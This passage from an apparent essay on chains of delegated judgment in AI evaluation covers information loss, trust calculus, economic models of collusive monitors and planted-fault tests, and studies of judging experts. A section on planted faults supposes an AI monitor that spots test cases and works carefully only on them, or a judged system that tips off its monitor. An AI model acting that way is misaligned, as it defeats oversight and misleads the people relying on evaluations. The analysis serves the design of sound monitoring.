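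### What later links cannot restore

A chain loses information about the matter, and adding cleverer people further along does not bring it back. This is a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. If a party knows about the matter only through the report it received, nothing it does with that report can produce more information about the matter than the report contained. In symbols, if X is the truth, Y the evaluator's report and Z the journalist's story, and Z depends on X only through Y, then:

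I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, or how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, a perfect report provides one bit of information. In the yes-or-no chain with 95% accurate links, about 0.71 bits remain after one link, 0.34 after four and 0.14 after eight. The information falls faster than one might expect from the drop in accuracy.

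A later party can still improve on how an earlier one used its information. If a journalist knows that an evaluator is too lenient, they can treat its passes with suspicion, but they can't tell from the passes alone which models deserved to fail. If they know that the evaluator nearly always gets the answer backwards, they can reverse it, because a reliably wrong report contains as much information as a reliably right one.

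The same limit applies to a superhuman AI judge, since how much any later judge can contribute depends on what information the earlier ones kept. The AI might find evidence of danger that every human reader missed if an evaluator publishes complete transcripts of its tests, but if the evaluator publishes only "pass", the AI can do little more with that than anyone else can.

A party can escape the limit by getting its own evidence. For example, a journalist could hire a virologist to repeat part of a test. The story would then draw on two lines of evidence, and the journalist might know more than the evaluator did. A reader can also skip a link by reading the evaluator's original report. This is a modern example of the advantage Hooper saw in writing, which is that a document everyone can read does not have to pass through people who each remember it slightly differently.

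### Endless chains and fading foundations

Reichenbach died without answering Lewis's challenge. Atkinson and Peijnenburg later answered it using the example of a bacterium called Barbara. Each bacterium has one parent, and in the example it has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had the trait and 0.04 if she did not. Finding the probability that Barbara has the trait seems to require the probability for her mother, then her grandmother, and so on back to the first ancestor.

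But the first ancestor hardly matters if she is remote enough. Let x be a probability that stays the same from one generation to the next. Then:

x = 0.99x + 0.04(1 − x)

The solution is x = 0.8. Each generation reduces the distance from 0.8 by 5%, so the probability ends up there wherever it began. Atkinson and Peijnenburg calculated Barbara's probability for the two most extreme starting points:

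| Generations between Barbara and the first ancestor | If the first ancestor lacked the trait | If the first ancestor had the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.914 |
| 25 | 0.589 | 0.853 |
| 50 | 0.742 | 0.814 |
| 100 | 0.796 | 0.801 |

*Conditionals All The Way Down*, a forum post on the same kind of problem, explains the effect as a narrowing range. A biologist who knows nothing about Barbara's mother can say that Barbara's probability lies between 0.04 and 0.99. Going back one more generation narrows the range to between 0.078 and 0.981, and each further step narrows it again.

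Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this fading foundations, and they think it removes the need for a foundation. Philosophers have usually assumed that a chain of reasons must get its justification from a starting point that is already justified. In Barbara's case, the starting point contributes less as the chain grows, and in an endless chain it contributes nothing, so all the support comes from the links. A person doesn't have to work through infinitely many links, since they can stop once the remaining ones would make too little difference to matter.

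Several critics reply that Atkinson and Peijnenburg have moved the foundation to the links, since they say the figures 0.99 and 0.04 come from observation and experiment. William Roche, in a review of *Fading Foundations*, points out that Atkinson and Peijnenburg therefore show how to get more justification from justification people already have, but not how to get any to begin with. In *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, he argues that their result is compatible with the view that justification needs a foundation. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* also accepts that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify a belief, and holds that this does not threaten foundations. *Probabilistic Regresses and the Availability Problem for Infinitism* (2014) objects instead that the mathematics does not explain how an endless chain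 could serve as somebody's reasons.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that anyone who doubts a conditional probability can support it with a further chain. They also stress that a conditional probability states what to expect if something else is true, whereas a traditional foundation states that something is true. They do not object to a foundationalism that accepts all this, so part of the disagreement is about the word "foundation".

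The critics have the stronger argument about delegated judgment. An accuracy of 95% for an evaluator means little unless someone has checked its verdicts in cases where they could find out the truth. A chain might not need an anchor at its far end, but people would still need anchors, in the form of cases with known answers, to learn how reliable its links are.

Fading foundations are also a problem for anyone at the end of such a chain. The biologist wants to know about Barbara, who is at the near end, and her ancestors matter only as evidence. But a reader who asks whether an AI model is dangerous wants to know about the far end. Suppose each party in a long chain reports danger 99% of the time if the previous party did, and 4% of the time if it did not. After a hundred links, there is about an 80% chance that the reader will hear that the model is dangerous, whether or not it is, so the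 reader will learn almost nothing from the report. The yes-or-no chain behaves the same way, except that its errors are symmetric, so the probability settles at one half.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe an exception that fits this reading. The starting point keeps its influence if the links approach perfection quickly enough along the chain. A long chain can therefore connect a reader to the facts only if its links lose very little information.

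### Jøsang's trust calculus

All these formulas need a figure for each link, and people can easily supply the wrong one. In the four-link chain with an accuracy of 83%, the reader might put in 95% for the journalist, which is a figure for functional trust. If the journalist's figure for referral trust is only 70%, the chain's accuracy falls to 65%.

Jøsang developed a method called subjective logic for calculating with referral trust. It describes an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Suppose Bob's opinion of Claire as a judge of mechanics is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and Claire's opinion of Eric's work is 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Bob multiplies Claire's belief and disbelief in Eric by his own belief in Claire, and counts everything else as uncertainty:

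- belief: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
- uncertainty: 1 − 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.24

If Alice trusts Bob's referrals as much as Bob trusts Claire's, repeating the step gives her 0.58 belief, 0.03 disbelief and 0.39 uncertainty. Both belief and disbelief have shrunk. This avoids the strange consequence of Laplace's calculation, because doubts about Claire do not become reasons to think Eric is a bad mechanic.

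To get a single probability, Alice multiplies her uncertainty by the share of mechanics who are good and adds the result to her belief. If half of all mechanics are good, her estimate is 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.39, or about 77%. After a very long chain of recommendations, she would have no belief or disbelief left, only uncertainty, and her estimate would return to 50%, the same as if she had never asked anyone.

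If Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Claire, Alice does not necessarily trust Claire. Jøsang treats trust as transitive only under the conditions on scope and referral that he set for the mechanic. If those conditions aren't met, Alice has no referral trust to use in the calculation. Some systems also cap the number of links in the chain, as website certificates can.

Evidence in general has the same limitation. Atkinson and Peijnenburg note that if one claim makes a second more probable, and the second makes a third more probable, the first may still not make the third more probable. For example, close ties to an AI company make it more likely that an evaluator had good access to a model, and good access makes an accurate report more likely. But the ties could also tempt the evaluator to be lenient, which might make an accurate report less likely overall.

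Support does carry over from the first claim to the third if the first bears on the third only through the second. Mathematicians call this the Markov condition. In the example, it would mean that once a reader knew how much access an evaluator had, learning about its ties to the company would not change how much they trusted its report. The data processing inequality depends on the same condition. The reader therefore needs to know how the parties are connected as well as how good each of them is.

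### Several chains at once

A person who cannot shorten a chain can consult more than one. If three independent chains are each right 83% of the time, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 0.92

The majority of five such chains would be right 96% of the time. With enough independent chains, the majority is almost certain to be right, as long as each chain is right more than half the time. If the three chains share all their errors, they always give the same answer, so the majority is right 83% of the time, the same as a single chain.

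Hooper calculated that if ten separate lines of tradition had each decayed to half of certainty but still agreed, together they would provide 1,023/1,024 of certainty. This works if "half" means that each line has an even chance of having preserved the story faithfully, since it is very unlikely that all ten failed. But Hooper also described a report with half its certainty as an even bet. If each line is no more reliable than a coin toss, even ten that agree provide no evidence.

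Real chains usually share some links. Suppose three newspapers rely on three different evaluators, but all the evaluators use the same test suite, which gives the right verdict 95% of the time. If each chain has three more links of its own, each also right 95% of the time, the majority of the newspapers is right about 90% of the time, compared with 92% if each evaluator used a separate, equally accurate suite. Adding more newspapers and evaluators would raise this towards 95% but not past it, because every chain repeats the shared suite's mistakes. Experimenters have measured how often different AI judges are wrong on the same questions.

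Goldman's warning about consensus also applies to chains. Suppose a reader begins at even odds and finds that three chains, each right 83% of the time, give the same answer. The reader should be 99% confident in that answer if the chains are independent, but only 83% confident if they share all their errors. Occasional disagreement would be a good sign, because it would show that the chains don't share all their errors.

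## Economic theory on who monitors the monitor

An evaluator that wants to keep a client may overlook a danger on purpose, a possibility the formulas for chains leave out because they treat errors as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. Economists ask what each party gains by doing its job badly, and how to change the rewards so that it gains more by doing the job well. They call a person who wants something done the principal and the person who does it the agent, a usage much older than AI agents.

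### Control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used control loss to explain why companies do not grow without limit. Each layer of a hierarchy carries out only part of what the layer above intends, and these losses compound. If every layer carries out 90%, people four layers below the owner carry out about 66% of what the owner intends.

An example with invented figures shows how this limits the number of layers. Suppose each manager supervises five people and every employee costs $100 a day. Only the bottom layer produces anything, and a worker who did exactly what the owner wanted would produce $200 of goods a day.

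| Layers below the owner | Workers in the bottom layer | Share of the owner's intention carried out | Output | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | $900 | $500 | $400 |
| 2 | 25 | 81% | $4,050 | $3,000 | $1,050 |
| 3 | 125 | 73% | $18,225 | $15,500 | $2,725 |
| 4 | 625 | 66% | $82,013 | $78,000 | $4,013 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | $369,056 | $390,500 | −$21,444 |

The owner should stop at four layers. Without control loss, each worker would produce $200 and cost less than $125, including a share of the managers' pay, so the owner could profitably keep adding layers.

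Calvo and Wellisz found that whether control loss limits a company's size depends on how managers supervise. It may do so if employees know when someone is checking their work, but if they can't tell, they have a reason to work all the time, and the number of layers sets no limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) are more pessimistic and conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable. They base this on a simulation in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, which adds changes in the quality of communication over time to Williamson's model.

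In a chain of delegated judgment, control loss narrows the question before anyone answers it. A government that wants to know whether an AI model is safe might ask an agency, which hires an evaluator, whose staff choose the tests. If each of these three preserves 90% of what the previous party wanted to know, the tests cover only about 73% of the government's question. Even if the staff ran every test perfectly, they could miss something the government cared about.

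### Why supervisors protect the people they supervise

Supervisors in these models may be lazy, but they honestly report what they see. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) dropped the assumption of honesty. In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent, and the supervisor and the agent can make a deal that the principal can't see.

Tirole's example is a factory where a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A production engineer examines a sample and tells the owner how many faults there are. The owner sees only that the pieces have been delivered. If the engineer is honest, the owner can simply pay him a fixed salary, so that he gains nothing by lying, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports many faults.

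But this arrangement gives the worker a reason to bribe the engineer to hide faults. Suppose a bad report costs the worker $100. The engineer loses nothing by hiding the faults, so if the worker pays him $50 to do so, each of them is $50 better off. The owner could offer the engineer a $40 bonus for every bad report, but the worker could still outbid it. A bonus of more than $100 would exceed anything the worker would pay, but the engineer would then have a reason to invent faults.

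Tirole concluded that in this example the supervisor becomes completely useless. The owner can get all of an honest supervisor's information for the price of his salary, but can't get any of it at any price from a supervisor who can collude. The result is this extreme because the owner has no other source of information about quality. If customers later returned the faulty pieces, the owner could base the engineer's pay partly on the number of returns.

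An owner could also have the supervisor bear all the gains and losses from the agent's work. An evaluator might, for example, have to pay for any harm caused by a model it had approved, though few evaluators could afford to pay for a major disaster. Tirole found that under this arrangement collusion costs the owner nothing if the supervisor does not mind risk. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort reach the same solution for such a supervisor in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, but a supervisor who dislikes risk wants some insurance, which weakens the incentive to be truthful.

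Tirole was thinking mostly of favours other than bribes. Workers who like their foreman may decide not to strike, and defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. Tirole cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen at France's state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. An AI evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next test may also have a reason to please the company.

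The supervisor tends to side with the agent because the agent knows what happened and can tell whether the supervisor has kept his side of a bargain. The principal finds it much harder to tell whether the supervisor has been loyal. A long relationship between supervisor and agent makes such bargains easier to keep, which Tirole thought might explain why organisations move managers around and hire outside consultants. Newcomers owe fewer favours but often see less of what happens.

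Collusion can also begin before a supervisor investigates. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish agreements to misreport what a supervisor found from agreements not to look. Someone who later checked the supervisor's records could find a false report in the first case, but in the second every report might be true.

An agent can influence a monitor with threats as well as favours. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a monitor who fears retaliation. If the principal acts on every complaint, the agent can tell from those actions that the monitor complained, and punish the monitor. Acting on every complaint is sensible when the monitor is sure to be truthful, but it may discourage a frightened monitor from complaining at all.

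### Whether guardians can guard one another

A principal who distrusts the supervisor could hire someone to watch him, but that person might collude too. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) considered whether rules can be enforced at all if every guard needs another guard. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned husbands that the guards they set over their wives were no more trustworthy than the wives.

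Hurwicz suggested that a few guards could watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Every guard is watched, so a fourth is unnecessary. Hurwicz said the circle works if being watched is enough to make someone honest.

That condition may not hold if the guards can make deals. Guard 1 has power over guard 3, who has power over guard 2, who is supposed to keep guard 1 honest. If guard 1 steals from the treasure, he can offer to overlook guard 3's misconduct if guard 3 puts pressure on guard 2. Strulovici (2021) makes this objection in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* and adds that in practice people rarely monitor their own monitors, even indirectly.

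Hurwicz had other answers besides the circle. He believed that some people, whom he called intervenors, obey the rules out of conviction and have enough power or standing to make others obey them. Physical devices can also enforce rules without guards. For example, spikes can slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. In a democracy, voters can remove officials who fail to supervise their subordinates, which gives the officials a selfish reason to supervise them well.

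Voters can be the last guardians only if they find out about the failure. Most voters are laypeople who rely on the chain to learn whether an AI model is safe. They might punish an official after a visible disaster, but not for ignoring a danger they never heard about.

Ambition can also motivate officials to police other officials. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share on to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt staff, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz called such evidence "casual empiricism". It is enough to refute the view that guardians can never be controlled, but it does not show how often they are.

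Strulovici analyzed a chain of monitors without scruples. The first monitor investigates a possible crime, the second investigates whether the first made an unfounded accusation, and so on. Investigations cost money and sometimes fail. A monitor who catches the previous one can take a bribe to keep quiet.

To prevent the bribe, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the penalty that person would suffer, for the same reason that the factory owner needed a bonus of more than $100. But a large reward tempts monitors to make accusations without investigating. Only a penalty from the next monitor can deter them, so that penalty has to be large too, and the next monitor's reward has to match it.

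If the chain ends, the last monitor has nobody to fear and no reason to investigate honestly. The monitor before him can therefore get away with a false accusation, and the problem spreads back to the beginning of the chain. An endless chain has no last monitor, but Strulovici proved that truthful monitoring is still impossible if there is any ceiling on rewards, because the rewards must keep growing. For example, suppose an investigation costs $100, detects a false accusation 80% of the time, and no reward can exceed $1,000. By his formula, each reward must eventually be at least 2% larger than the one before, so the rewards would at some point exceed $1,000.

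Strulovici took this as evidence that institutions depend on ethical behaviour. His theorem implies that a principal can't make up for a lack of honest monitors by hiring more dishonest ones to watch the others. Real chains may still work, because real monitors often have scruples.

### Testing the monitor with planted faults

A principal can avoid hiring another monitor by giving the first one a problem whose answer the principal already knows. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) explains how, using the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, employs Bob to count the money in the till every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. She is too busy to check.

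If Ann pays Bob a fixed wage, he can skip the counting and make up an answer. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one every night, and if she pays a bonus for finding none, he will never report one. Rahman's solution works as follows:

1. On some nights, Ann secretly takes money from the till before Bob counts it.
2. Bob reports whether the money matches the bills, without knowing whether she took any.
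3. If Ann took money, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. If she took none, she pays him only if he reports that everything matches.

Bob now has to count the money to find out which answer will get him paid. Ann can check his answer against what she secretly did, so she doesn't need anyone else to check his work.

The payments have to be large enough. Suppose that counting takes effort that Bob values at $10, and that Ann takes money on one night in ten. If she pays him $20 for either correct answer, then after subtracting his effort he makes $10 a night by counting, but he averages $18 by always reporting a match, so he won't count. If she pays $180 for correctly reporting a mismatch and $20 for correctly reporting a match, he averages $26 by counting and $18 by always reporting a match or always reporting a mismatch.

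Rarer tests cost less to arrange but require larger rewards. For Bob to count, the reward for catching a mismatch must exceed the cost of counting divided by the share of nights on which Ann takes money. The reward must therefore be more than $100 if she takes money one night in ten, and more than $1,000 if she does so one night in a hundred. In Rahman's general model, too, the payments grow without limit as the tests become rarer.

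Rahman also addressed the regress, arguing that the principal needs to discourage only shortcuts that could change the monitor's reports, and can do so with planted faults. No test could detect a shortcut that produces the same reports as proper monitoring whatever the workers do. But such a shortcut would catch dishonest workers just as often, so the principal has no reason to prevent it.

Organisations already use similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of bombs onto the screens of airport baggage inspectors. Customers of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, mix in images whose quality they already know. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see who would hand them in.

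The tests work only if the monitor can't find out which faults are planted. In another of Rahman's examples, the owner sometimes secretly tells a worker to do nothing, to see whether the monitor notices. If the worker tells the monitor about these instructions, both can avoid work. Rahman acknowledges this weakness, and Strulovici adds that the method is vulnerable to corruption between the principal and the worker.

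Ann's contract also has the drawback that Bob loses his pay for truthfully reporting a mismatch if a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing. In Rahman's workplace example, the worker loses pay when the monitor catches him, so he works whenever the owner tells him to and there are no unplanned faults to report. AI developers can't deter unknown faults in this way, so an evaluator should expect to find some. Developers could instead ask the evaluator to identify each fault precisely and pay it for every planted one it finds, without a penalty for reporting others. But someone would still have to judge whether the other faults were real.

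### Planting faults when the system is more able than the principal

Ann can test Bob by creating a shortage herself, because missing money looks the same whoever took it. A company could similarly test an evaluator of ordinary software by inserting a known bug and seeing whether the evaluator finds it. This becomes harder when the principal can't understand an AI system's work.

The principal could still plant crude mistakes, perhaps by changing a sign in a long proof, but not the subtle mistakes that only a more able system would make. An evaluator that catches every planted mistake might still miss all the subtle ones. Rahman's reassurance about undetectable shortcuts would not apply here, because in his model the principal can tell the worker to do anything the worker is able to do. The evaluator's shortcut would fail only on mistakes that the principal cannot plant, so the principal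 would not discover it.

The principal could ask the AI system to plant the faults in its own work, since it could make subtle ones. But the principal would then have to rely on the system's list of the faults, with no independent way to check that the list was complete. Like Rahman's worker, the system would also know about the test and could tell the monitor.

If the monitor is a capable AI system, it may recognise planted faults because they look different from natural ones. It could then work carefully only on the tests, like the employees in Calvo and Wellisz's analysis who know when someone is checking on them. The principal could make the tests harder to recognise by using genuine mistakes that the judged system made earlier, as long as the monitor has not seen them before. But the principal could use only the mistakes that somebody had already found.

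## Experiments on people judging those who know more than they do

In Rahman's restaurant, Bob can find a mismatch whenever he counts the money, so the owner only has to give him a reason to count. Rewards help less when a monitor can't tell good work from bad even after trying. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that people can reliably use technical knowledge to judge an expert only if the expert knows less than they do. A strong chess player can see that a beginner has blundered, but a beginner who watches a grandmaster give up a queen can't tell whether it is a blunder or a brilliant sacrifice.

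If Collins and Evans are right, a reader who knows less than a journalist, and a journalist who knows less than an evaluator, must use other grounds to decide whom to trust. Sociologists and psychologists have tested parts of this claim, often on small groups.

### Collins and Evans's ways of judging experts

Collins and Evans list five ways of judging experts:

| Way of judging | What the judge relies on | Example |
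|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous discrimination | The social sense that people acquire by living in a society | Most people know that astrologers have no place in a scientific debate |
| Local discrimination | Experience of particular experts or places | People near the Sellafield nuclear plant doubted its reassurances because it had been less than open before |
| Technical connoisseurship | Familiarity with the results of a skill, without the skill itself | An architect can tell whether someone has laid tiles properly |
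| Downward discrimination | Knowing more than the person judged | Someone who knows a little science can reject a protester's claim that genetically modified crops are radioactive |
| Referred expertise | Experience in another technical field | A manager from high-energy physics runs a gravitational-wave project |

Ubiquitous and local discrimination require no knowledge of the subject. *Transmuted Expertise* (Collins and Weinel, 2011) describes them as using social expertise to make technical judgments. For example, someone who can't assess the technical evidence for the Moon landings can still reason that a huge conspiracy would have leaked, and that the Soviet Union would gladly have exposed a fake. A reader's posted notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, call ubiquitous and local discrimination "omni-directional" and the other three "down-directional".

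Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, consider everyday judgments of an expert's demeanour too unreliable to contribute to a technical debate. Practice might improve these judgments. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, argue that trial judges meet experts from many fields over a career and can learn to choose between their accounts of what scientists agree on, whereas jurors have much less practice. Caudill and colleagues call for studies of how well judges would do this, so the size of their advantage over jurors is unknown.

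Collins and colleagues later divided referred expertise into two kinds. Technical referred expertise means applying skills from one field in another, which requires learning to talk with the new field's specialists. Referred discrimination is an understanding of how scientists behave, which a manager can use in a new field without learning the science. Experienced managers know, for instance, that scientists often present their own approach as simple and ready to use and insist that rival approaches will fail. A journalist who has covered drug companies for years might bring the same scepticism to AI companies.

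A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) objected that the book's classification does not help a juror or a patient decide which experts to trust, or even which fields are relevant. The criticism is fair because the table sorts judgments by what they rely on and does not measure how often they are right.

### Interactional expertise

Collins and Evans think people can understand a skill without practising it. They use the term interactional expertise for a command of a field's language without the ability to do its work, which they call contributory expertise. Their examples of interactional expertise in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) include peer reviewers and sports coaches who do not play the sport themselves.

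People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time, and reading is a poor substitute. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) warn in *Expertise and public policy* that people who read technical papers can overestimate their understanding, partly because they don't know which papers specialists take seriously.

Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, gives an example from the field he had studied since 1972. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the search for gravitational waves, published a paper linking them to gamma-ray bursts. To an outsider, the work looked as if it might deserve a Nobel Prize. Collins asked physicists what they thought of the paper and found that none of them had read it, because they had stopped believing Weber's claims years earlier.

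Experts therefore also use social knowledge to judge one another, and Collins found this knowledge hard to keep up to date. When news of a possible detection reached the physicists in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 people and roughly knew only 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, shows what an outsider can do with interactional expertise. LIGO was a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Barish told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the low noise level needed, so the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for increasing the light in the detector, which the larger machines would need. Barish said it had not, and agreed that adding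 it could introduce new noise, though he thought engineers could deal with that.

Collins found a gap in an argument that might have satisfied someone who had only followed the explanation. But he could not tell whether the gap mattered, and LIGO later detected gravitational waves. An evaluator with interactional expertise might similarly ask an AI company the right question and still need a specialist to assess the answer.

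### Imitation games

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with imitation games, in which judges try to distinguish a real member of a group from someone pretending to be one. Blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins explains that blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

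In another game, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

The rules left out much of what physicists do. They banned mathematical questions, and the organisers removed obvious signs of style from the answers. Collins admits that he could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus. The judges could, but the written answers did not require these skills. This was a failure of downward judgment, the kind that Collins and Evans consider reliable. It suggests that a judge's greater knowledge helps only when the test lets the judge use it.

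In 2015 Collins tried a more elaborate version with eight new questions. The people who answered were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the answers without names, giving each person a total of up to 32 points:

| Who marked the answers | Gravitational-wave physicists | Collins | Astronomers and astrophysicists | Social scientists |
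|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two physicists from other specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The social scientists with no knowledge of the field gave everyone about the same mark. Physicists from other specialties were only slightly better at recognising a specialist, and one of them marked almost at random, so general scientific training apparently helped little.

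The results for social scientists who knew Collins's work are harder to reconcile with the claim that people can judge technical expertise only in those who know less than they do. The specialists gave this group's answers only 17 points, but markers from the group gave the specialists' answers 27 and their own group's 20. They seem to have recognised better answers than they could write. There were only two such markers, so this is only a hint, but recognising a good explanation is often easier than producing one.

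Collins himself mistook a better answer for an error. One question asked why a future detector would sit underground, and he thought all the physicists had answered it wrongly. He later found that specialists had changed their minds over the previous decade about which disturbances mattered most, and that he had missed the change.

### Low scorers who see better answers

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning studied similar mistakes in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). In one experiment, 84 Cornell University students took a grammar test and estimated how well they had done compared with other students. The lowest-scoring quarter were on average at the 10th percentile, but put themselves at about the 61st.

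A few weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited back the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of the students. Each student graded five tests that other students had completed, which covered a wide range of scores, and then estimated their own standing again. The low scorers did not lower their estimates, even though they had now seen better work than their own. The high scorers, who had underestimated themselves at first, raised their estimates after seeing other students' mistakes, which made those estimates more accurate.

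The grading is better evidence about how people judge others. For each student, Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between the grades the student gave and the true scores. The correlation averaged about 0.37 for low scorers and 0.66 for high scorers. Low scorers could tell better tests from worse ones to some extent, but not nearly as well as high scorers.

In their manuscript *The Cassandra Quandary*, Dunning and Jeremy Cone asked more directly whether people recognise when others know more than they do. They found that people were better at identifying less knowledgeable peers than more knowledgeable ones. People tend to judge others' answers against their own, so when a better-informed peer disagrees with them, they assume the peer is wrong.

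A simple calculation shows how much accuracy a judge can lose this way. Suppose a judge marks a true-or-false quiz by comparing other people's answers with their own, and everyone's errors are independent. A judge who is right 90% of the time will agree with an equally good peer on 82% of the questions:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The same judge will agree on 58% of the questions with a peer who is right 60% of the time. A weaker judge, who is right 60% of the time, will agree with the stronger peer on 58% of the questions and with the weaker peer on 52%. The gap between the peers falls from 24 percentage points to 6, so the weaker judge needs nearly twenty times as many questions to detect it equally well. Each judge also agrees with their own answers every time, so both will rank themselves above both peers.

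The better peer still ranks higher, even with the weaker judge. In this model, a judge who does better than chance can judge those who know more, but only slowly. If the judge and the weaker peer make the same mistakes, however, the judge may prefer the weaker peer no matter how many questions there are.

### Statistical objections to the Dunning–Kruger effect

Low scorers' tendency to overestimate themselves became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Part of the effect would appear even if low scorers knew as much about their own ability as everyone else did. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the lowest quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, while the highest quarter, whose average is the 87.5th, would underestimate themselves by only 22.5.

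Luck adds to the pattern. Some people score in the lowest quarter because they had a bad day, so a self-rating based on their usual ability looks inflated. This is regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme score on one measure tend to be less extreme on another.

Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued that regression to the mean, combined with most people's belief that they are better than average, could explain Kruger and Dunning's results. Kruger and Dunning replied that correcting for the unreliability of their tests left most of the low scorers' overestimation in place. They had also found that low scorers judged themselves more accurately after a short lesson in logic, which regression does not explain.

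Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tried to avoid the problem by not dividing people into quarters. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, they asked 929 adults to rate their own intelligence and then gave them a reasoning test. If low scorers had less insight, their self-ratings should have been more scattered than other people's or followed their test scores less closely. They found neither pattern.

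Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) found more support for Kruger and Dunning. They repeated the grammar and logic experiments with much larger samples and compared the results with a model in which everyone estimates their own ability rationally. The model fitted better when they assumed that low scorers were also worse at telling whether each of their answers was right. The two studies are compatible, since people might judge their general intelligence about equally well and still differ in how well they notice mistakes on a particular test.

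These objections weaken Kruger and Dunning's evidence about how people see themselves more than their evidence about how people judge others. The difference in grading accuracy does not depend on comparing a self-rating with a score, so regression to the mean in self-ratings cannot have produced it. But the difference comes from only 36 students, who were judging grammar, where even a weak judge has years of practice.

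### How well experts rank one another

Someone who can't judge experts could ask the experts to judge one another, as Goldman's novice does when consulting a meta-expert. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman and colleagues, 2011) tested this by asking groups of experts to predict how well they and their colleagues would do on sets of questions, then scoring everyone's answers. The experts tended to agree about who would do best, but their rankings did not predict the scores well.

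The experts may have all ranked colleagues by the same visible signs, such as seniority and reputation, in which case their agreement would add little evidence. The questions also may not have measured some of the qualities they respected in one another. A senior scientist could be excellent at designing studies but mediocre at estimating quantities. Still, for getting accurate estimates, a scored test was clearly a better guide than the experts' opinions of one another.

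Conference reviewers judge the work itself. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent each of 166 submissions to two separate committees, with the authors' names hidden. The committees reached different decisions on 43 papers, or 26%. Since each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, each rejected more than half of what the other accepted. If both had accepted 22.5% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers and found disagreement on 23%.

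Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 experiment, later looked at how often the papers were cited. They found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations for accepted papers, but they did find one for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

This fits the idea that people are better at judging those who know less than they do than those who know more, but it has other explanations. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations also depend on fashion and the authors' fame. The disagreement between the committees is firmer evidence, because even qualified reviewers often couldn't agree on which papers were good enough.

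### The surprisingly popular answer

A group can sometimes find the right answer to a question that most of its members get wrong, without anyone judging who the experts are. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) showed how in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*. They asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted, which they called the surprisingly popular answer.

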